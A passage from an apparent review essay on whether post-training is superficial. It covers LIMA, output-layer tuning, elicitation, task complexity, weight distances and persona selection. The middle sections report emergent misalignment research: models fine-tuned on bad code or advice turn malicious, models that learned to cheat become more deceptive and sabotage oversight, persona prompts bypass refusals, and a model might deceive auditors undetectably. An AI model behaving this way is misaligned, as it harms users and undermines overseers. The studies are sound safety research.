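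They add that the total number of mistakes correlates more strongly with reasoning errors than with format errors. For the smaller model in mathematics, the squared correlation is 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for format errors. This is weak support, since the correlations seem to rest on only four versions of the model, and a wrong answer to a reasoning problem will nearly always contain a reasoning error.

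In a more persuasive comparison, researchers trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24%. Such a judge evidently rewards a chatty explanation even when the answer is wrong. This weakens the original evidence for LIMA, which consisted mostly of such preferences. However, part of the accuracy gap might also come from format, because the mathematics examples taught the model to work in short steps and mark its final answer.

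The extra examples may have taught the model new ways of reasoning, or made it use more reliably what it could already do. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) favors the second explanation for a similar result, in which fine-tuning on 1,000 samples brought a model to the level of an early OpenAI reasoning model. It argues that the samples taught the model to write out reasoning it already had, and that pretraining limits how well it can reason. But a thousand worked solutions might also teach a useful method.

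Raghavendra and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) extends their finding to a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The model learned the form of an answer from a little fine-tuning on it, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning.

### Using facts from after pretraining

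Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether post-training helps a model use facts that were not in its pretraining data. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's knowledge ends, and wrote two questions about each. One asked about the event directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus). The other required a further step, such as identifying that artist's father (Billy Ray Cyrus).

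They compared the base model with a version they had post-trained on older two-step questions. That training taught the model to recall the relevant event first and then reason from it, but included no news from after the cutoff. They then supplied the new facts either by fine-tuning the model on them or by putting the right fact in the prompt. The fine-tuning used the direct questions, so the two-step questions are the better test. The table shows the percentage of two-step questions that each model answered correctly.

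| Model | No new facts | Fine-tuned on the facts | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Post-trained on two-step questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Before either model was given the new facts, the post-trained model scored 15 points higher than the base model. Fine-tuning on the facts added 25 points to the base model's score and 28 to the post-trained model's, so post-training made little difference to that gain. But when the fact was in the prompt, the post-trained model gained 44 points and the base model 22. Post-training seems to have mainly helped the model use facts in its prompt.

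Some of this benefit came from general practice in answering questions. When the researchers trained the base model on the LIMA examples and then put the fact in the prompt, it answered 48% of the two-step questions, 14 points above the base model's 34%. The two-step training, which taught both a way of reasoning and a layout for it, accounted for the remaining 23 points between 48% and the post-trained model's 71%.

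Fine-tuning raised the base model's score on the direct questions from 8% to 65%, which shows that it can add facts. This refutes the claim that models learn *all* their knowledge in pretraining. It is much weaker evidence against the original wording, because a hundred facts add very little to what a model learns from trillions of tokens. The new knowledge was also unreliable, and invented details about the events remained a major cause of wrong answers.

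### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A transformer's layers process the text and produce a list of numbers, h, at the current position. A final matrix, W, turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token probabilities. Chen and colleagues count a gain from post-training as superficial if changing only this final step can produce it.

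To isolate it, they froze the layers of a base model and added an adjustable matrix ΔW to its output layer:

$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

They then trained ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the post-trained model, measured by KL divergence. They used the post-trained model's probabilities as the target because ordinary training examples might have taught the base model something the post-trained model hadn't learned.

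On tests of safety and toxicity, Llama 2 base models with 7 and 13 billion weights often gave harmful or toxic answers, but with the new output layer they gave none, like Meta's chat versions. Fine-tuning the same base models on the LIMA examples had made them slightly worse on both tests. The new output layer did less well in mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model gives true and informative answers.

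| Test and model | Base | Base with new output layer | Chat version | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K), 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K), 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |

Overall, Chen and colleagues put the superficial share at 58% for mathematics and 78% for TruthfulQA.

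One example from Chen and colleagues suggests why the share in mathematics is neither zero nor 100%. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. With the new output layer, it begins "To find the total cost", works out the three subtotals correctly, and then adds them up to $894. The chat version gets the same subtotals and the right total, $694. A different opening was enough to make the base model work in steps, which improved its mathematics. But getting each digit of the sum right depends on combining several earlier numbers, and that happens in the layers the researchers had frozen.

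They also found that the base and chat models differ most over roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. The new output layer removes almost all of the difference in those tokens, but less of it later on. In another experiment, they attached a small module holding the superficial knowledge to a model that had lost its safety training, and recovered 88% of the training's effect. So for refusing openly harmful requests, post-training can act much like a layer that can be removed and put back. These tests don't show whether the restored model would also refuse prompts that disguise the harm.

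### The argument from current practice

Nathan Lambert (2025), who also worked on Tülu 3, bases his argument in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on how developers build models today. He made much the same case in March 2025 in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter, Interconnects.

He calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong but accepts a good part of it. He thinks the base model determines most of what a finished model can do, and he uses the term "elicitation" for how post-training brings this out. He compares this to Formula 1, where a team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains more from a year of adjustments than it would from the next chassis.

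He rejects the idea that the adjustments are small or merely stylistic. He says a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores in chat evaluations, but these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a range of reasoning tests. These chains are in one sense a style of answer, but the model also uses them to reach the result.

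Lambert cites published figures for some of his premises. When his colleagues revised the post-training of a small model called OLMoE, its average score rose from 35 to 48. But he says they left "the majority" of pretraining unchanged, not all of it, and he counts midtraining as part of post-training. Some of the 13-point gain may therefore come from late base-model training.

Post-training can take a lot of computing time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion weights, took four weeks on 200 processors, or about 134,000 processor-hours. That is 12% of what Ettinger and colleagues report for the Olmo 3 base model of the same size. These figures don't show how much post-training changes the model,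 because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing time to generate trial answers.

The number of post-training stages has also grown. A 2026 review of recipes in Interconnects lists four for GLM-5, a Chinese model: supervised fine-tuning, then separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks, and general use.

Other premises have weaker support. Lambert quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that most of the improvement in two versions of its Claude model came from post-training, but Amodei said this on a podcast and gave no measurements. Lambert's statement that Meta wouldn't train its chat models on the LIMA data alone is plausible, but he cites no source for the reason he gives. His "rough industrial norm" of a million prompts for supervised fine-tuning is his own estimate, although the Tülu 3 dataset is close to that size.

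His conclusion has also shifted. In the 2025 essay, he called the success of reinforcement learning "the ultimate endorsement of the elicitation theory", because practice on a few thousand problems did more for a model than millions of worked solutions. In the September 2026 version of the book, he expects elicitation to describe only lighter post-training, not the most compute-intensive models. This is a forecast based mainly on the growth in computing time, not yet a finding about what those models learn.

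### Cheap to reach, but costly to perfect

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to these critics. They argue that the hypothesis need not predict that a few examples bring a model to its peak. In their version, it predicts only that a base model needs little added information to reach a given good score. They raised Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% on GSM8K with an addition no larger than a single image file. Much larger additions brought no substantial improvement, and the researchers suggest that reaching the model's peak may take considerably more information.

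The power-law results are compatible with the revised hypothesis. On the fitted curve, Llama 3 8B reaches more than half of its final mathematics score with the first 100 of 7,500 examples. The curve keeps rising after that, but the hypothesis does not require it to stop.

The critics had some grounds for their reading, because Zhou and colleagues did not specify how well a model should perform after training on a few examples. The revised version by Vergara-Browne and colleagues drops the claim about format. A hundred worked solutions contain little information, but they may teach a model how to approach a problem. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also decline to set a limit on how much information counts as superficial, which makes their version harder to refute.

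The finding that reasoning errors keep falling after format errors level off therefore still counts against the original hypothesis, but not against the claim that pretraining makes good performance easy to reach. The reply does little to weaken Lambert's position, because he already agrees that most of a model's potential comes from pretraining. He mainly disputes the idea that bringing out that potential takes little work.

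Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue, against Chen and colleagues, that superficial knowledge need not sit in the output layer. When they adapted Olmo 3 7B to GSM8K, training only that layer gave low accuracy and required more added information than better methods did. The output layer is large, with more than 100 million weights in the smallest Llama 2, and a much smaller change elsewhere in the network may have a larger effect. So the 42% of the mathematics gain that Chen and colleagues could not reproduce does not measure deep knowledge. Their results still show that a new output layer is enough to make a model refuse openly harmful requests, but that the full gain in mathematics depends on changes in earlier layers.

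*Represented but misread* gives separate evidence that post-training reaches below the output layer. In one test, models judged whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. In the two model families with a checkpoint for every stage, supervised fine-tuning changed how the models answered, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. The models' internal representation of the texts changed much less, which fits the idea that pretraining supplies the knowledge. But post-training changed more than the models' style. On average, it made them worse at telling the two kinds of text apart, and in a second test it made several of them better at judging whether negated statements were true.

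## The view that post-training selects a character the base model already contains

Zhou and colleagues think post-training adds little to a model, while their critics point to how much it changes a model's performance. On a third view, both are partly right. A base model can already portray many characters, and post-training selects which one answers the user. This requires adding little to the model, but it affects more than the format of the answers. A character also has opinions, a temperament and limits on what it will do, so changing the character can alter answers on subjects the training examples never covered.

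The writer janus set out an early form of this idea in "Simulators" (2022). Janus argued that a model trained only to predict text can simulate characters who have goals without being an agent with goals itself. Marks, Lindsey and Olah give Anthropic's current statement of the view in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They claim no originality and name janus among several predecessors.

### From predicting text to playing the Assistant

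Marks and colleagues argue that base models learn to represent what a speaker believes and wants because this helps them predict how text such as a forum argument or a politician's speech will continue. When a base version of Claude completed a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it had David write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model learns to simulate in this way "personas".

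A chat is also a text, with two speakers, the user and the Assistant. A model that predicts the Assistant's lines needs some idea of who the Assistant is. Researchers could turn a base model into a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen helpful conversations in its prompt. Post-training does the same job more thoroughly, because each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Marks and colleagues state this in words, but it has the form of Bayes' rule:

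$$P(c \mid D) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, c)$$

Here P(c) is the base model's initial probability that the Assistant is character c, D is the training set, and each factor is the probability that c would answer prompt x_i with y_i. If the training set includes an answer that a patient expert would give but a prankster would not, the expert becomes more probable and the prankster less probable.

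Training leaves a range of possible Assistants, and the conversation narrows that range further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain why people can get around refusals by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples give the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in this particular conversation complies with such requests.

The view is mainly about conduct, and it allows post-training to teach new abilities. No character in the pretraining data knows the format in which Claude calls software tools, so Claude has to learn it in post-training. Marks and colleagues describe this as the model learning that the Assistant knows the format. Their view is therefore consistent with the finding that mathematics scores keep rising with more examples. They also accept that a model sometimes drops the character altogether. For example, when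 a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued as if it were in the middle of a Python script.

### Bad code, bad advice and a change of character

A finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) persuaded many people of this view. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named "emergent misalignment". *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational.

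Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested for it in other settings. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the resulting models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical.

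Training on every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while training on the sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong advice about cars gave a list that began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong advice. The table summarises the main variations.

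| Training | Effect on unrelated answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
| The same, on a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
| Learning to cheat on real coding tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary human-written data | Misalignment only if the model became slightly incoherent or was slightly misaligned already |

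The reinforcement learning experiments trained OpenAI's o3-mini using only scores for its answers, with no example answers. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that general malice is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. For some of the trained models, the written reasoning before an answer also referred to a character, such as a "bad boy" persona or "AntiGPT".

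The erosion of safety training can't fully explain why narrow fine-tuning makes models misaligned. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes this fine-tuning as eroding safety alignment, which is a simpler explanation because it needs no characters. If safety training is a thin layer, almost any further training might wear it away and expose the behavior underneath. Models without safety training are the best test of this, since they had no such layer to lose. With supervised fine-tuning, they became about as misaligned as their safety-trained counterparts. The correct-answer sets also involved just as much further training and did no comparable damage. Under reinforcement learning, however, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the others, so erosion may still be part of the explanation.

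### Features that control the change

Wang and colleagues then analyzed GPT-4o's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and researchers can often tell what it represents by finding the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features.

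Wang and colleagues ran the model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 features whose activity had increased. They then steered the original model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations as the model generated text. Ten features stood out for their control over misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text and on prompts that use a persona to get around the model's refusals. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine relate to sarcasm.

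The increase in this one feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. The feature was already more active when 5% of the training answers were bad, although the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad answers reached about 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found the same pattern outside OpenAI in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which compared four open-weight models before and after such fine-tuning. Training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web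 documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The weakened safety features suggest that the erosion account and the character account are both at least partly right.

Anthropic's 2025 work on "persona vectors" extends the idea to other traits. Marks and colleagues report that adding a direction for evil, sycophancy or making things up to a model's activations induces that trait. Training data, instructions in the prompt and examples in the prompt can all move a model along the same direction. Since a prompt changes no weights, if prompting and training shift the same internal quantity, the training has probably adjusted something that was already there.

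Most of this evidence about base models is indirect. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-4o only after post-training, and an autoencoder that learned its features from pretraining text will be biased towards concepts that occur in such text. The persona vectors break down into finer features, such as insults and conspiracy theories, that are active on pretraining documents. This, too, links the features to the data without testing how a base model behaves. Marks and colleagues concede that inherited features may simply be easier to interpret than those that arise in post-training. If so, current tools would make inheritance look more common than it is.

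Even taken at face value, the evidence can support either view. A supporter of the surface view can point out that the model already represented the villain before fine-tuning, and that training on a few thousand examples only made that representation more active. The change was also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%.

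But training on six thousand code samples changed the model's answers about politics, relationships and human nature, and led it to answer a question about money with a plan to rob a bank. A thin layer that teaches format should not have such broad effects. Defenders of a structural change have this kind of breadth in mind. The repair was also incomplete. The model that recovered through training on health advice stopped giving malicious answers in general, but it remained more likely to write insecure code than the one that recovered through training on secure code.

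### The Assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the character that developers want, rather than the unwanted one in the misalignment studies, and tested base models more directly.

The researchers made a list of 275 roles, from lawyer and tutor to ghost and leviathan. For each role, they wrote five instructions and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They averaged the model's activations over the answers in which it played the role well enough, which made each role a single point in activation space. They did this for Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, then looked for the direction along which the points differed most.

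In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical figures to roles such as consultant and reviewer. The default Assistant lay almost at the consultant and reviewer end, but it was somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions. Lu and colleagues define the "assistant axis" as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other roles, which gives nearly the same direction.

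Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to fully adopt an assigned role. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With steering, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, poetic prose.

Lu and colleagues fed the answers of the post-trained Gemma to its base version, and the main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. So the base model distinguishes between these characters when it processes their words. Lu and colleagues also used the axis from post-trained models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 in completing openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant led to completions with more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

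Marks and colleagues cite this as proof that post-training did not create the axis. But Lu and colleagues extracted the axis from post-trained models, so the experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the direction already meant something like "helpful professional" in the base models. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mainly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training.

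They also found that post-training holds the model near this character only loosely. They had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message largely predicted where the next answer would fall on the axis. Qwen gave harmful answers more often when it was far from the Assistant, though the correlation was moderate and depended on the role. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon is more harmful.

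If drift causes some of the harm, preventing drift should reduce it. Lu and colleagues set a floor τ under the component of the activations h along the axis v:

$$h \leftarrow h + \max(\tau - \langle h, v\rangle,\, 0)\, v$$

The formula leaves h unchanged when the component is above τ and otherwise raises the component to τ. The researchers tested this on prompts that ask the model to play someone who would help with a harmful request. These prompts had succeeded in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a role. Applying the minimum at several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. A single direction therefore accounts for much of this safe behaviour, although more than 40% of the harmful answers remained.

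### Predictions the other views don't make

If training examples act as evidence about a speaker, the same answer should have different effects depending on what it implies about that speaker. Someone who adds a flaw to code unasked is probably careless or hostile, while someone who adds one on request is following instructions. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on the same insecure code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly ask for it. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for their view, and a theory about format does not predict it. But there may be a more mundane cause, which is that a request for insecure code makes an insecure answer more probable even before training, so the loss is smaller and training has less to change.

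Other cases are harder to explain that way. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, and gave the number of American states as 38. Another model was trained on many documents stating that an AI called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it followed this description and replied in German, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

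A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that much of this is hindsight. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so one could also have claimed success for the theory if the fine-tuned models had stayed benign. One of the post's authors replied that the flaws in the training set look deliberate, and estimated that about a sixth of the examples give everyone full access to a file for no reason. The commenter disagreed about how suspicious the code looks, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away and asked for surprising predictions made in advance.

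Bayes' rule helps show what each side gets right. Suppose the base model considers a careless programmer 100 times as likely as a malicious one, and each training example is 5% more likely if the programmer is malicious. After 100 examples, the two would be about equally probable, so a low starting probability is little protection against a large and consistent training set. After 6,000 examples, malice would be all but certain, and the model should give malicious answers nearly all the time. But according to the same author's reply, broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models, though it is more frequent than before. Training evidently doesn't follow the rule strictly. Marks and colleagues also think that equating fine-tuning literally with Bayesian updating goes too far.

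### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. Someone who knew everything about the Assistant's character might still fail to predict the model's behavior if something else also influenced it. They consider several possibilities for what that other influence might be.

| Picture | What lies behind the Assistant | Could it override the Assistant? |
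|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator without goals | No |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between characters | Only by switching characters |
| Actor | Another human-like character, playing the Assistant | Yes, if it plays the part unfaithfully |
| Narrative | A story in which the Assistant appears | Yes, if the story takes a dark turn |
| Shoggoth (a tentacled monster) | The model itself, with alien goals | Yes, and it could drop the character entirely |

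The router could let a model deceive users without portraying a deceitful character. A model trained to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics might learn to portray a liar, or it might learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who sincerely doesn't know. In the second case, an auditor who searched the activations for signs of lying would find none.

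One experiment counts against the strict version of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message that promised a harmless dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model usually gave each about 50%. The difference held across many variants. A neutral simulator should have had no reason to favor heads in the user's message, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text outside the Assistant's own turns.

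That is hard to reconcile with the view that post-training changes only the surface of the Assistant's answers. But it doesn't show that a shoggoth exists, because the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Outside the chat format, post-trained models still mostly continue text as base models do.

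### Long reinforcement learning as the hard case

Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. Networks trained by reinforcement learning from random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go without seeing any human games. Marks and colleagues expect language models to reuse characters because that is an easy way to fit the training data, and because current post-training mostly rewards things a helpful person might do. They accept that far more post-training, or training on tasks unlike anything people do, could produce goals that don't belong to any character. They have the impression that their account did not become less accurate at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offer no measurement.

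Another commenter expects reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually instead of replacing it. The resulting character would descend from a human-like one but resemble nobody in the pretraining data. One of the post's authors compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which share an ancestral structure but now look very different, and the commenter agreed. If the commenter is right, post-training first selects a character and then turns it into something new.

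The strange behaviour recorded so far doesn't settle whether this view is right. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 once called "3 + 5 = 8" incorrect and then correct in the same answer. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model simulating its character badly. They may well be right, but if every inhuman act counts as poor simulation, no such act could refute the view. A more demanding test is whether a model persistently pursues a goal that no person or fictional character would have, because poor simulation wouldn't explain that.

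In the work of Wang and colleagues, the models that learned to cheat on coding tasks come closest to such a test. They became more deceptive but not villainous in general, and one scored 0% on the 44 questions. Even so, training had strengthened that model's toxic persona feature, which responds to disreputable characters in ordinary text, although plenty of humans would also deceive an overseer to pass a test.

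## How large the change is, in bits and in weights

The three views differ partly over how much post-training adds to a model. Researchers have tried to measure this by counting how much information someone must add to a base model before it does well at a task, and by comparing a model's weights before and after post-training. Both methods often find a small change, though a small change can still have a large effect.

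### The shortest program that reaches a score

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measures information by the length of a computer program. In this framework, a task T consists of a range of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are written problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P whose average score is at least δ:

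$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Such a program has to contain everything it uses. To solve 90% of school mathematics problems, it would presumably have to be very long, because it would need to understand English, plan the steps and calculate the answer. A second definition gives the program a model's weights θ and doesn't count their length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

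The first quantity minus the second is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that the first quantity is large and the second is small for many useful tasks.

Task complexity is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses needs a program of about a million bits. Task complexity extends this measure to tasks with infinitely many inputs and to scores below 100%.

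### Turning prompts, data and adapters into programs

No procedure can calculate task complexity exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs of different lengths and recorded how well each one did. Each program consists of a Python script and a file of added material. Its length includes both, but not the model or the software libraries that the script loads.

Some programs hold a compressed prompt, which the script unpacks and places before each question. Others hold compressed training examples, which the script unpacks and uses to fine-tune the model before it answers the questions. The longest programs hold weights, either as an adapter (a small set of extra weights that the script attaches to the model) or as a full new set.

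The compression uses the model's predictions. With a method called arithmetic coding, a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, one with 99% takes 0.014 bits, and one with 1% takes 6.6 bits. The compressed length of a text is therefore its total next-token loss, measured in bits. Examples that resemble what the model would have written anyway take very few bits. A worked solution of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 80%, would take only 32 bits, or four bytes.

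### Hundreds of bytes for most of the score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested two Olmo 3 models and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights. The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and following precise instructions, such as avoiding commas (IFEval). The table gives their main results for pretrained models. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation.

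| Pretrained model and task | Program length in bits | In bytes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 4,358 | 545 bytes | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 1.2 million | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 5 million | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 | 499 bytes | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B, precise instructions | 25 million | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% (its best) |
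| SmolLM3, mathematics | 50 billion | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% (its best) |

With no added material, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program about as long as a short paragraph of English raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Going from there to 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits.

Most of the 545 bytes may not concern mathematics. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, and the script for a prompting program alone takes 463 bytes (3,704 bits). If the 545-byte program was one of these, its compressed prompt took up only 82 bytes (654 bits).

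The result is good evidence that pretraining supplied nearly all of what the model needs to solve most school mathematics problems. The prompt that enables it to solve them changes no weights, and 82 bytes can't hold the rules of arithmetic, let alone English.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared pretrained models with post-trained ones. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. For the post-trained version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1,250 bytes) made almost no difference. They conclude that post-training makes strong performance much easier to reach, because a user no longer has to supply the missing information.

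That description is useful, but it doesn't support the surface view. The program can use the post-trained weights without counting them towards its length, so its length would fall whether post-training had put a kilobyte or a gigabyte of information into them.

### What the figures leave out

Each length is an upper bound. A short program proves that the complexity is low, but when researchers find only a long one, a shorter program may still exist. The bound for SmolLM3 is probably very loose. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 48 billion bits, so a program of about 50 billion bits is roughly the size of a complete new copy of the model. That length doesn't show that SmolLM3 lacked 6 gigabytes of information about school mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to find shorter programs by combining training examples with a few adjustable weights. This didn't improve their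 results, and they don't know whether that means the bounds are nearly tight.

They also can't estimate a task's complexity when no model is given, because that would mean finding the shortest program that solves the task from scratch. They therefore have no figure for how much information pretraining contributes.

The work of finding a program doesn't count either. An adapter may be the product of training on 395,000 mathematics examples, but only the finished adapter adds to the length. The measure also leaves out the time a program takes to run. The rules of Go and a training procedure fit into a short program, and with enough computing time that program can produce a superhuman player from random weights. Superhuman Go is therefore a simple task by this measure, even without a pretrained model, although the network clearly learns a great deal while the program runs.

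The same applies to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program could reproduce a whole training run from the prompts, the code that checks answers and the random seed, because the model writes the answers it learns from. The GSM8K dataset takes up about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. Training on it for weeks would not increase the number of bits needed to reproduce the run, whatever the model learned.

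The comparison between pretrained and post-trained models has a further weakness. The developers of both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 included training data for the GSM8K and IFEval tests in their post-training mixes, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect. In most of their experiments, the researchers also used the pretrained model from before midtraining. If they did so here too, some of the difference comes from midtraining, which more than doubled the smaller Olmo 3 model's average math score.

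### How far the weights move

Researchers can compare weights directly, without choosing a task. In *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) compared eight base models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, to their developers' post-trained versions. A model stores its weights in several hundred tables, and post-training had changed nearly all of them. It changed all 291 tables in Llama 3.1 8B and all but two small ones of the 339 in Qwen2.5 7B.

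Wang then measured the size of the change in each table with two quantities:

$$\cos = \frac{\langle W, W'\rangle}{\|W\|\,\|W'\|}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\|W' - W\|}{\|W\|}$$

W is a table of weights before post-training, and W′ is the same table afterwards. The length ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The cosine is 1 when two tables point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The relative distance ε is the length of the change, W′ − W, divided by the length of W.

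The average cosine within a layer was above 0.99 for all eight pairs, but the cosine changes little even when the weights change moderately. If the change is at right angles to the original weights, the cosine is about 1 − ε²/2, where ε is the relative distance, so a relative distance of 14% still gives a cosine of 0.99. The relative distances differ far more between models than the cosines do.

| Base model and its post-trained version | Mean relative distance |
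|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (an earlier release) | 14.0% |
| Gemma 1 2B (an earlier release) | 61.0% |

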